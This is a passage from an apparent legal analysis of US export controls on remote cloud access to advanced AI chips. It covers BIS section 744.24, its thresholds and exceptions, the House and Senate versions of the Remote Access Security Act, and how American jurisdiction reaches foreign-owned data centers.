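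BIS also adds up computing across "linked data centers", which are sites connected so that they pool their machines, share work and keep copies of the same data, operating as a "unified whole". If an operator rents the Shanghai developer 500 H100s in Osaka and 400 in Frankfurt, each site alone is below the threshold. But if the sites are linked, the total is about 14.2 million and the operator needs a license to add chips at either one for that purpose. Large cloud companies connect most of their sites in some way, so the rule's effect on them depends heavily on how closely sites must be connected to count as linked.

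The developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators. This would work fairly well for running a finished model, since each site can answer users' questions by itself. Training one large model across ten sites is much harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly. If the sites were connected for training, BIS could argue that the developer had linked them, but an operator that didn't know about the other nine would have a good defense.

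### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose products and videos for users. It reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

The exception depends on what the customer is running, which an IaaS provider often can't see. A Shanghai retailer could rent 1,000 H100s in Osaka to suggest products to shoppers without its provider needing a license. If the same retailer used them to predict which warehouses will run out of stock, the provider would need one, because a forecasting system isn't a recommender system. The forecasts don't seem more dangerous than the suggestions. BIS could fix this by granting such licenses readily, but the provider would still have to apply.

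A customer can also change what it runs within hours. ByteDance, for example, recommends videos and develops large language models, and the same chips can do both. A provider that relies on the exception would probably want a written statement of use, a contract that forbids other uses and a way to detect signs of a change, such as a sudden shift in how much data the chips exchange. None of these would show for certain what the customer is doing.

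### What an operator has to find out

Under the rule's KYC duty, BIS requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. They have to find out whether anyone in Country Group D:5 or Macau owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. These checks go further than the license test. The Singapore startup with Chinese investors may not trigger a license requirement, but its provider still has to find out about the investors.

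An operator in Osaka with 300 business customers therefore has to find each customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, add up the chips that Chinese and other listed companies use, and check which of its own sites are linked. It also has to keep this information current, since a Chinese company can buy a customer in the middle of a contract.

The 2024 CIP proposal focused on individual owners, so it might have missed a subsidiary of a widely held Chinese corporation. Section 744.24 covers that subsidiary because of its ultimate parent. It does not apply to a hacker from any country who rents ten servers with a stolen passport, though the CIP was meant to identify such a customer.

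BIS describes the due diligence as "part of complying with this new control", which leaves some doubt about whether the agency could punish careless checks alone. An operator that never asked its customers anything but turned out to have no Chinese ones would not have made an unlicensed transfer. If it had a large Chinese customer, its failure to ask would be evidence that it had avoided finding out. The duty concerns customers rather than computer security, but BIS can add cybersecurity requirements as conditions of the licenses it grants under the section.

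It can be hard to say who must apply, as in the Malaysian arrangement described at the start of this report, which involves an Irish owner of the chips, a Delaware cloud company, a Singapore reseller and a Malaysian owner of the building. When the use changes after delivery, BIS puts the duty on the owner or operator of the data center "or other party making the transfer". The reseller probably knows most about the Shanghai developer, but the cloud company decides which machines the reseller gets. If the cloud company asked who the reseller's customers were and got a false answer, it may lack the knowledge that triggers the requirement. If it never asked, BIS would probably argue that it had blinded itself.

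### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries

The new control builds on an older restriction on what Chinese companies can buy. Since November 17, 2023, BIS has required a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever the company is located. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Tokyo can't order H100s for its own data center in Osaka unless BIS licenses the shipment.

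The AI Diffusion Rule made this requirement harder to follow. BIS originally put it in section 744.23 of the EAR as an end-use control. In January 2025, BIS moved the part covering the most powerful chips, which the EAR label ".a" items, into section 742.6, where it became part of a new worldwide license requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, and exporters began to ask whether the older requirement still applied. Baker McKenzie pointed out that the requirement for the less powerful ".b" items had stayed in section 744.23. Under the most permissive reading, the Tokyo subsidiary therefore needed a license for the less powerful chips but not for the most powerful ones.

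BIS rejected that reading in its guidance of May 31, 2026, explaining that the headquarters requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered it. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) treats the ambiguity as resolved. BIS seems to have read the regulations correctly, since an announcement about enforcement can't repeal a requirement and section 742.6 still contained this one. An exporter that shipped chips during the confusion has a better argument that it lacked fair notice, because BIS had told the public that it wouldn't enforce much of the same section.

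"Until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide" data center operators that already had the chips to stop using, storing or servicing them. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), this relief extends to data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. It does not make the original shipments lawful.

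These earlier rules concerned companies that receive chips, so the Tokyo subsidiary could still rent the same chips from a Japanese operator in the same building. Section 744.24 now restricts such rentals if they are large enough. Buying may still be harder than renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will review applications under section 744.24 case by case. By contrast, when the bureau dropped its presumption of denial for some chips in January 2026, the change applied to users in China and Macau, so a Chinese subsidiary elsewhere that wants to buy chips apparently still faces that presumption.

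### Controlling the chip because of the customer

BIS requires a license for the chip itself, when someone ships it or when its use changes after it arrives. It hasn't declared that renting out a chip is an export, so the old opinions that put computing capacity outside the EAR can stand as interpretations of the word "export". However, an operator can no longer rely on them when serving large Chinese customers abroad.

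The requirement for new shipments has a solid basis in ECRA. Section 4813 lets the Secretary of Commerce list end uses that threaten national security and restrict exports for those uses. It doesn't limit them to the owner's own work. If a factory uses an American machine tool to make parts for a missile company, the tool has a missile end use, even though the missile company never touches it. A chip that does calculations for a Chinese AI developer is in much the same position.

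Changes of use are more debatable. ECRA defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, so BIS can find a transfer even when the chip stays in its rack. But it is unclear whether a new tenant counts as such a change. An operator in Osaka could argue that its chips have always had one use, providing computing to paying customers, and that replacing a Korean customer with a Chinese one changes that use no more than a new passenger changes the use of a taxi.

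BIS could answer that the tenant is a new end user, but this is the weaker argument. The EAR define an end user as a person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, and a tenant never receives the chip. If the tenant is in Shanghai, the change of user also doesn't take place entirely "within the same foreign country". Finally, BIS has required a license since 2023 for Chinese companies that receive even one advanced chip. If every tenant were an end user, every small rental would already have needed a license, and the threshold of 12 million would make no sense.

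The better answer is that the end use has changed. BIS has defined supplying large amounts of computing to companies from certain countries as an end use, and the operator begins that use when it crosses the threshold. The chip runs in Osaka, so the change happens within Japan wherever the customer is.

The operator could object that BIS could then regulate any service by describing it as an end use. For example, BIS could require a license when a translation bureau in Frankfurt starts using American-made laptops to translate contracts for a Chinese bank. Congress expressly gave BIS power over services for a list of weapons and military subjects, and a court might doubt that Congress also meant to include all other services that involve American equipment.

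This objection has some force, but a limit in ECRA would probably save the rule. BIS may list only end uses it has determined are a threat to national security and foreign policy. BIS has a serious argument for listing large-scale AI computing, which it links to weapons design, cyberattacks and disinformation, but no comparable argument for listing contract translation. However, section 744.24 applies regardless of military purpose, which makes the link to those threats less direct. The comic book translator would be a good plaintiff if a court would hear its case.

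BIS calls the rule a logical extension of the controls on purchases. This is reasonable as policy, because a company that can't buy 5,000 chips in Osaka gets most of the same benefit by renting them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3 that there was "largely no difference" between remote use and physical possession, according to Rogelberg's *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (2026). But this similarity is only a reason for BIS to have the power to control remote access, and BIS must still show that the words "end use" grant it.

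### Services that began before the rule

Section 744.24(b)(3) gives data centers that provided significant computing to these companies before November 19, 2026 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The rule also has a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way.

The operator must have the license by the deadline, not just a pending application. A 1995 executive order gives the government up to 90 days to decide an ordinary export license application or send it to the President. An operator that took two weeks to identify its Chinese customers could apply in early December and still be waiting when the deadline passes. BIS could solve this by letting operators continue service while it considers their applications.

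Morrison Foerster asks how the deadline interacts with the exception for recommender systems. In its explanation of the rule, BIS mentions the exception directly after the deadline and applies it to "the license requirement" without qualification. The natural reading is that a data center whose only large Chinese customer recommends videos can continue operating without a license.

The legal basis for the deadline is the weakest part of the section. Suppose the operator in Osaka began renting 1,000 H100s to the Shanghai developer in June 2026 and continues without any change after the rule takes effect. Nobody ships a chip, and ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer requires a change, so it is difficult to say what the operator would need a license to do.

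This may explain the unusual penalty. BIS threatens future restrictions, such as refusing the operator's next license or requiring a license for all its purchases, and it can impose these without proving a violation. Most operators need new chips every year or two, so the threat is serious. A fine for continuing the June contract would be much easier to contest. BIS would have a stronger case if the operator added chips for the developer or signed a new contract for a different project.

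Whether older rentals needed licenses also matters for past conduct, since BIS generally has five years to bring a civil penalty case. BIS made several statements about earlier deployments with Chinese tenants, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. There are good reasons to doubt that such rentals generally needed licenses before November 2026. BIS wrote in 2009 that computing capacity was outside the EAR and did not withdraw that view in May 2025. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, export controls before the rule "did not bar data centers from providing remote access" to places where shipping the chips would need a license. BIS also invited operators to continue the rentals during the 90-day period, which an agency would not normally do if it thought they were already illegal.

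Others also described the rentals as lawful. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies "legally" rented chips abroad. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the end of loopholes that China had used "for years". Huang went further and told the senators that remote access was "a feature of the last policy". These remarks don't bind BIS, and Huang had a commercial interest in the issue, but they would help an operator argue that it had no fair warning.

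BIS has a stronger case against some older deployments. If a Chinese company's subsidiary received chips without a license after November 2023, the shipment was probably illegal whatever happened afterwards. A US person who knowingly trained a model for Chinese military intelligence probably broke the law too. BIS has a much weaker case against a Japanese operator that bought its chips lawfully and rented them to an ordinary Shanghai company.

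### Chips that never leave the United States

Section 744.24 doesn't require a license for the Shanghai developer's rental in Virginia because no chip leaves the United States. BIS said the rule was meant to stop customers from getting around export restrictions through data centers in third countries, so this gap fits that purpose.

The gap is small compared with rentals abroad but far exceeds the threshold. Rogelberg reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centers in the United States. Most of that access is ByteDance's, and the center expected the company to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. At the B200's TPP, that is roughly 180 times the threshold for requiring a license abroad. The estimate is very rough, with a range of 10,000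 to 200,000 chips, but even the low end is about 30 times the threshold. Some of these chips may serve ByteDance's remaining interest in TikTok's American business and have little to do with training new models.

Chinese companies do little renting in the United States, even though it is legal. Rogelberg cites the Carnegie Endowment's explanation that Washington can more easily collect intelligence inside its own borders. The new rule could make these companies more willing to rent there, since renting elsewhere abroad now often requires a license.

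Suppose an operator rents the Shanghai developer 500 H100s in Virginia and wants to send 400 more to a linked site in Osaka for the same customer. The 400 chips alone are below the threshold, but the two sites together are above it. Because the rule covers data centers "wherever located", BIS could count the Virginia chips when deciding whether the Osaka shipment needs a license. BIS still couldn't require a license for the Virginia rental.

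The government might come to prefer rentals inside the United States. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of technology controls, considers a scenario in which Trump steers Chinese demand toward large American cloud companies. In that scenario, computing power installed in the United States falls from a peak of seven times what Chinese companies have in 2027 to between three and five times by 2030. If the United States instead enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws its licenses for H200 sales, the ratio in 2027 is 12 rather than 6. Rhodium combines several policies in each scenario, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of section 744.24. They suggest, though, that the number of licenses BIS grants could matter as much as the text of the rule.

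### A rule without prior comment and with little court review

BIS released the rule on a Monday and it took effect that Thursday. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally requires an agency to publish a proposal, take comments, respond to the important ones and wait 30 days before a new rule takes effect. Section 4821 of ECRA exempts BIS from these steps and from the APA's provisions on court review.

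BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. It can change the rule in response but has no legal duty to answer them. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing across sites. Both are good topics for comment because BIS could clarify them without giving up the control. The comment period is less useful to operators with existing Chinese customers, because it closes only four weeks before their license deadline.

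ECRA's bar on ordinary court review matters most for arguments that the rule is unreasonable. Without it, a cloud company could ask a judge to set aside the 12 million threshold because BIS hadn't explained it, or the recommender exception because it treats similar systems differently. Under ECRA, the company would have to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers, the test that the Chinese textile company faced in *Changji Esquel*. The Supreme Court made this no easier in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), where it compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

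Under that test, the requirement for new shipments would almost certainly survive, and the one for changes of use probably would too. A challenge to the 90-day deadline is the most likely to succeed, because ECRA requires a "change" and an unchanged rental doesn't involve one. BIS could still reply that it has only announced how it may treat future license applications, which ECRA lets it do.

Constitutional claims are a separate possibility, since courts don't readily assume that Congress meant to bar them. An American cloud company could claim that BIS violated its right to due process, but the government doesn't usually owe companies individual hearings before it adopts a general rule. A Japanese operator with no property or business in the United States may have no constitutional rights to assert.

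The operator would have a better chance to make its case if BIS tried to fine it. ECRA requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing on the record before BIS imposes a civil penalty, and the operator could argue there that its tenant had not changed the chips' end use. But it would have to risk a violation to get that hearing. A fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, and 1,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each bring in about $17.5 million a year, so the operator could owe about $35 million if it lost.

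Companies may pull back from Chinese customers before anyone tests the rule. In early December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman wrote in *No Red Flags* (2026) that suppliers and investors were "putting the brakes on anything related to China". A data center operator that depends on loans and a steady supply of chips could lose both if it insisted on a doubtful legal right to serve Chinese customers, and dropping them might be cheaper than applying for a license.

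## The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could close the Virginia gap by adding remote access to ECRA. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do so, H.R. 2683, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. A narrower Senate bill with the same name, S. 3519, has been in committee since December 2025, and neither bill is law.

### The House bill

ECRA lets the President control the movement of items and certain activities of US persons. H.R. 2683, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would add a third power, over "the remote access of items" under US jurisdiction by a foreign person, even if no chip moved or changed use.

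The bill defines remote access by four conditions:

- a foreign person gets access to an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service;
- that person is somewhere other than where the item is;
- the access is "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent";
- the Secretary of Commerce has determined that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

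Until the Secretary makes that determination, using an item over a network doesn't count as remote access, and BIS can't regulate it under the new power. The determination concerns the item and its use, and the bill doesn't mention particular customers or countries. So if the Secretary found that using advanced AI chips could pose a serious risk, BIS could require a license to rent them to a bank in Frankfurt as well as to a developer in Shanghai. "Could" is also a low standard, and ECRA's exemption from ordinary court review would make the finding hard to challenge.

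The negligence condition is odd because it grammatically describes the foreign person's state of mind, although the drafters may have been thinking of careless providers. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), a law firm's analysis, interprets it as requiring at least negligence about the fact that someone is accessing the item remotely. A separate sentence keeps the existing standard for criminal liability, so prosecutors would still have to prove that a violation was willful.

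The bill would let BIS license remote access, attach conditions to the licenses and tell individual companies that they need one. Violations would carry ECRA's existing penalties. BIS could also bar a violator from using controlled items remotely or providing them to others, so a cloud company could lose the right to serve foreign customers on its advanced chips. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS could bring cases against US and foreign companies.

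Before any of this could take effect, as Latham & Watkins pointed out, BIS would have to write regulations specifying the items, the license requirements and how it would review applications. It would also have to tell two congressional committees about the risk, how it would address that risk and the economic effects, but it wouldn't need their approval.

### The narrower Senate bill

Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced S. 3519 with two cosponsors. Among other limits on the new power, the Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) covers only items on the Commerce Control List, which BIS identifies by specific technical descriptions. The House bill also covers ordinary goods and software that are subject to the EAR but not on the list.

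The customer must be a "foreign person of concern". The term covers the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, companies located or headquartered there, companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, and anyone "subject to the jurisdiction" of those governments. The last group is hard to define. It could include a German carmaker's branch in Shanghai, and perhaps a Chinese citizen living in Munich.

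The customer must also be outside the United States and use a "cloud infrastructure service", which the bill equates with IaaS as the National Institute of Standards and Technology defines it. Finally, the Secretary must determine that use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk. The bill's examples include surveillance designed to undermine human rights and training AI models that make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction. Read strictly, "has demonstrated" would require evidence from past use, which might not exist for a new chip. BIS could probably answer that the use of similar chips had already demonstrated the risk.

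The power granted by the Senate bill would expire after ten years. Within the first year, Commerce would have to publish a report that covers, among other things, how to protect license applicants' privacy and reduce their costs.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, considers the restriction to IaaS too narrow. The IAPS paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* points out that a developer can also train a model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the servers and the customer supplies the data and code. It recommends adding such platforms, known as Platform as a Service, while keeping the limit to items on the Commerce Control List.

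This criticism seems right. A Chinese developer gets much the same benefit from 5,000 chips whether it manages the servers itself or pays the provider to do so. The Senate definition might even encourage providers to sell Chinese customers a more managed service, because the provider could argue that BIS had no power to require a license. BIS could dispute that the service was managed if customers still controlled the machines, but it would be better for Congress to fix the definition.

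The table shows how the two bills would apply once the Secretary had made the necessary finding about advanced chips.

| Arrangement | Could BIS require a license under H.R. 2683? | Under S. 3519? |
|---|---|---|
| A Shanghai developer rents 5,000 chips in Virginia from its office | Yes | Yes |
| It trains the same model on a managed platform in Virginia | Yes | Probably not |
| It sends engineers to Ohio, who log in to the Virginia servers from there | Probably | No, because the access is from inside the United States |
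| A Beijing company's Tokyo subsidiary rents chips in Osaka | Yes | Yes, because of its parent |
| A bank in Frankfurt rents chips in Virginia | Yes | No |

### From chips to finished software

The House bill could also apply to people who use software online without renting a server. Its definition of remote access covers any network connection, so IAPS and Baker McKenzie both read it as including software as a service. A foreign engineer who designs circuits with controlled software on an American server could need a license, even though BIS said in its 2014 letter that such use was not an export of the software.

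AI models could be covered in the same way. IAPS describes a letter in which the Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed a license to export or transfer two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on controls on military intelligence uses and users. It defined the restricted transfers as sending or taking a model out of the United States, so it was unclear whether Anthropic also needed a license to let a foreigner ask the model questions online. Anthropic shut off access to the models, which suggests it thought it did need one.

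Under the House bill, BIS could restrict remote access to a model without having to describe that access as sending the model abroad. IAPS researchers don't think this is a reason to exclude online software from the bill, but they want Congress to set clear limits. The Senate bill would largely avoid the issue because it covers only IaaS.

The broad definition would also raise smaller questions. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS decided in 2016 that sending or storing unclassified technology with strong end-to-end encryption is not an export under certain conditions. Companies rely on this rule to back up files on foreign servers. Because the rule concerns exports, BIS would have to decide whether to write a similar exemption for remote access.

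### Rented chips and worried providers

Supporters argue that banning a company from buying chips achieves little if it can still rent them. In a February 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and three cosigners cited a report that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had secured access to 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a Japanese provider. IAPS estimates that if China rents the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, as reports suggest, this would add about 60 percent to its supply of advanced computing.

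These examples support a control on rentals, but since November they have been weaker evidence that a new statute is needed. At the B200's TPP, Tencent's 15,000 chips total about 540 million, 45 times the threshold in section 744.24. The Japanese provider would now generally need a license to add chips for Tencent, even without new legislation.

Nobody spoke against the bill in the House debate, and much of the case against it comes from law firms that advise cloud companies. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warned that it could significantly disrupt compliance systems that providers had built on the understanding that computing power is not an export. Providers would need to verify more customers and document more transactions. Latham & Watkins advised companies to plan for losing cloud services while a license application is pending.

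These concerns are reasonable because the text before the House covered every foreign person. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill's definition covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau, but that limit is in the Senate bill. Sponsors may intend to restrict only Chinese AI developers, but a later administration could use the House text against customers in allied countries.

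American providers worry about losing customers to foreign competitors. For advanced chips, they would lose fewer under the bill than under the customer-identification rule proposed in 2024, because the bill applies whichever company operates the chip. A Frankfurt bank that moved from an American provider to a German one would still be using chips under US jurisdiction. Foreign providers could more easily replace ordinary software and servers with products outside the EAR, which is a good reason for Congress to limit the bill to listed items, as the Senate version does.

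Lawmakers have changed the scope before. The bill the House passed in September 2024, which stalled in the Senate, covered only listed items, according to the text from the U.S. Congress. The version introduced in April 2025, as reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act*, dropped that limit and had no serious-risk test. It would also have let the Secretary add "any other form of access" by regulation. Before passing the bill, the House removed that clause and restored a risk test, but it didn't restore the limit to listed items.

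### The bills in December 2026

S. 3519 is still in the Senate Banking Committee, as far as the public record shows. PolicySoup's tracking page for the bill listed no hearings, committee reports or amendments as of June. Freshfields suggested in July that Congress might pass the measure as part of the annual defense bill, which it almost always enacts.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of that bill on December 8. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, lists three export control measures in the bill but not the Remote Access Security Act. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish report, lists the same three and predicts that votes in both chambers will follow.

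Those measures address different problems. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a July 2026 news article from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a role in decisions on chip exports and ban sales of the most advanced chips to countries such as China for 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track their chips abroad, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

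The defense bill probably leaves out remote access, since reports that list its export control measures don't include it. Some doubt remains because, in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), Banks says that unnamed measures from McCormick, Cotton and Ricketts are "baked into that bill as well", and McCormick and Cotton both sponsor S. 3519. If Congress doesn't pass either version before its term ends on January 3, 2027, both bills will expire and sponsors will have to start again.

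### Letting providers report their customers

On June 26, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a much smaller measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to do so. The legal obstacle is presumably the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may tell the government about their customers.

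The bill would help an American provider that sees signs of a weapons project but can't prove it. The provider could give Commerce the customer's name and let officials investigate. However, voluntary reporting isn't a KYC duty, and a provider that doesn't ask its customers for information will have little to report.

Providers may also hesitate to report because a report would show that they had suspicions, and if they kept serving the customer, BIS could use it as evidence of knowledge in a later case. A promise not to penalize providers that report promptly and cooperate would make the measure more useful.

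The Cloud Security Act also wouldn't make any rental illegal. If an ordinary Shanghai company rents 5,000 chips in Virginia to train a commercial model, it isn't clear what "misuse" the provider would report. The act would work better alongside the Remote Access Security Act, which could give BIS the power to stop the rental.

### Does the bill show that BIS lacked the power?

McCormick's claim that BIS "has no authority to require a license" seems to help anyone challenging section 744.24. They could argue that if Congress needs a new law to control remote access, BIS didn't have the power to control it in November 2026.

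The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate customers' remote access to chips. BIS restricted new shipments of chips under its existing power over exports, and Congress can add a power over remote access without implying that BIS lacked the power to restrict those shipments.

This argument has slightly more force against the rule on changes of use. Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent controlled chips in an overseas data center. BIS now requires a license for many such rentals, but the sponsors evidently didn't think BIS already had the power to do so. However, they were describing the law eleven months before the rule, when BIS had never tried this approach, and they may not have considered it.

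Courts also give little weight to bills that haven't passed. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), the Supreme Court called a failed proposal "a particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute. One reason is that legislators may decline to pass a bill because they think existing law already does what it proposes. It is similarly unclear why remote access was left out of the December defense bill. Negotiators might have omitted it because the November rule made it less urgent, because industry objected, or because they cared more about other measures.

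A challenger would do better to point out that Congress wrote ECRA in 2018 without mentioning remote access, after BIS had said publicly for nine years that computing capacity was outside the EAR. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration couldn't regulate tobacco, partly because Congress had repeatedly legislated on the understanding that the agency lacked that power. The comparison is weak, though, because Congress had passed six laws specifically about tobacco, whereas nothing in ECRA shows that legislators had read BIS's letters on cloud computing.

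Passing the bill could cause BIS more trouble than letting it expire. Courts usually presume that an amendment changes the law, so an operator facing a fine for an earlier rental could argue that the rental had been legal until Congress acted. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating in the text that the amendment implies nothing about BIS's existing powers, but neither bill does so.

### What BIS would gain after November

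The largest addition to BIS's authority would be power over data centers in the United States. Both bills cover items under US jurisdiction wherever they are, including all items in the United States. BIS could therefore require a license before the American company rents its 5,000 chips in Virginia to the Shanghai developer. BIS would no longer need a shipment, evidence of a military purpose or a declaration of emergency.

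Either bill would also give BIS a better basis for the February 2027 deadline in section 744.24, because BIS could then require a license for continued access even if nothing about the rental had changed.

The House bill has another enforcement advantage because it regulates access "by a foreign person", so BIS could require the customer to have a license. The Senate bill focuses on the "provision" of access, which would put the duty mainly on the provider, although its penalty section also refers to people who access items remotely. Even so, BIS would usually find the provider easier to deal with, since a fine on a developer in Shanghai may be impossible to collect.

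Neither bill would extend US jurisdiction to new hardware. If a Malaysian company offered computing on Chinese-made chips that weren't subject to the EAR, BIS would still have no item to control.

### Licensing first, customer checks second

The bills would mainly let BIS require licenses. Neither contains a KYC program or requires providers to collect passports, verify owners or keep access logs, and passing either one wouldn't by itself impose any duty on providers.

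BIS could then use the licensing power to require customer checks. ECRA already lets it demand "measures for compliance" with export controls, and both bills would delete "export" from that provision. Suppose BIS required a license to rent more than 1,000 advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A provider in Virginia couldn't follow the rule without knowing where its large customers were headquartered, so BIS could reasonably require it to find out before opening an account. BIS could also demand records to check that the provider had done so.

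A customer-identification duty would have to match the control it supports, so BIS would have trouble using a license requirement for large AI clusters to justify identity checks on everyone who rents a small web server. Under the House bill, BIS could try to widen the control by finding that foreign hackers' use of ordinary servers poses a serious risk, and then issue something like the 2024 customer-identification rule under ECRA. That would avoid relying on an emergency the President has to renew every year, but it would apply the bill beyond AI chips, which its sponsors mainly talked about. The Senate bill would limit such a program to listed items and customers linked to four countries.

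The same reasoning would apply to cybersecurity duties. BIS could require strong log-in security to stop a licensed customer from sharing its account with a blacklisted one, and it could set stricter terms in individual licenses. A general rule that every American data center must protect its customers' model weights would be harder to defend, because someone who steals a finished model hasn't necessarily gained access to the chips that trained it.

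Both bills would also add remote access to the activities that ECRA lets BIS monitor. Neither bill contains instructions for how BIS should monitor it, and neither overrides the Stored Communications Act. BIS could ask a provider how many chips a customer rents, but that act would still restrict BIS's access to more detailed records.

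## A foreign-owned data center: which American powers reach it

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company runs a data center in Johor, Malaysia, with 5,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The company has no American owners, staff or offices, and it wants to rent 1,000 of the chips to the Shanghai developer.

Most of BIS's powers don't apply to this company, because it isn't a US person and doesn't supply Americans with technology. American law applies to it mainly because of the chips it owns.

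### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under American law

A chip made in the United States stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes, however often it is resold. This rule doesn't cover most of Nvidia's chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and designing a chip in California doesn't give it American origin. But TSMC started making some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025.

A foreign-made product can also fall under the EAR because of the American parts inside it. The de minimis rule sets the minimum share:

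US share (%) = value of controlled US-origin parts ÷ value of the finished product × 100

A foreign-made product is usually subject to the EAR if controlled American parts account for more than 25 percent of its price. A part counts as controlled only if it would need a license when shipped to the same destination by itself. If a Korean factory builds a $500,000 computer around four controlled American AI chips worth $100,000 in total, the share is 20 percent, so this rule alone would not put the computer under US jurisdiction. An ordinary AI server made with American chips would be well above the limit, because the chips account for most of its price.

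Under the remote access rule, sellers can no longer rely on the de minimis rule for the targeted data centers if they know, at any point in the supply chain, of the prohibited use. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision. If the Korean computer is going to a data center that supplies large amounts of computing to the Shanghai developer, BIS looks through the computer to the four chips inside, and the seller needs a license.

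The foreign direct product rule matters more in Johor, because it doesn't require any American parts. The version for advanced computing is in section 734.9(h) of the EAR and has three steps:

1. The item must be an advanced AI chip, a computer containing such chips, or one of certain related products.
2. It must be the direct product of listed US technology or software, such as chip design programs. Alternatively, it can come from a plant that is itself a product of such technology or software, or that uses essential equipment of that kind.
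3. It must be going to a destination the rule covers.

An H200 passes the first step because of its speed. It passes the second because Nvidia designs it with American software and TSMC makes it with machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. Almost every advanced chip factory uses such machines, so the second step excludes very few advanced chips.

The third step used to exclude Johor. In its revision of the chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the rule to three groups of countries that already faced stricter controls, leaving out close partners. Malaysia was in none of them. A chip sold from Taiwan to a purely Malaysian company was therefore probably outside the EAR, unless it passed through the United States or a Chinese buyer was behind the purchase. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the third step to all countries in January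 2025, and BIS kept that change when it rescinded most of the rule in November 2026. Without that change, BIS would have much less authority over the chips in Johor.

Chips that arrived from Taiwan in 2024 pose a problem for BIS. It would presumably argue that the current rule applies to any new transfer, whatever the law was at the time of sale. The owner could answer that it bought the chips free of American conditions and that a later regulation can't impose them.

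The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expanded its jurisdiction this way several times. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two more versions of the rule. One covers certain chipmaking equipment and the other covers items for blacklisted companies involved in making advanced chips, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), a law firm's summary.

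ECRA gives the President power over "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" but doesn't define that phrase. A challenger could argue that Congress didn't mean to let BIS decide how far its own jurisdiction extends. BIS has a good answer, because some form of the direct product rule had existed since 1959 and Congress left it alone when it passed ECRA. But that history is weaker support for a rule that covers nearly every advanced chip in the world than for having a direct product rule at all.

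### The license requirement for five countries

Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS chose the five because it sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion" there. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

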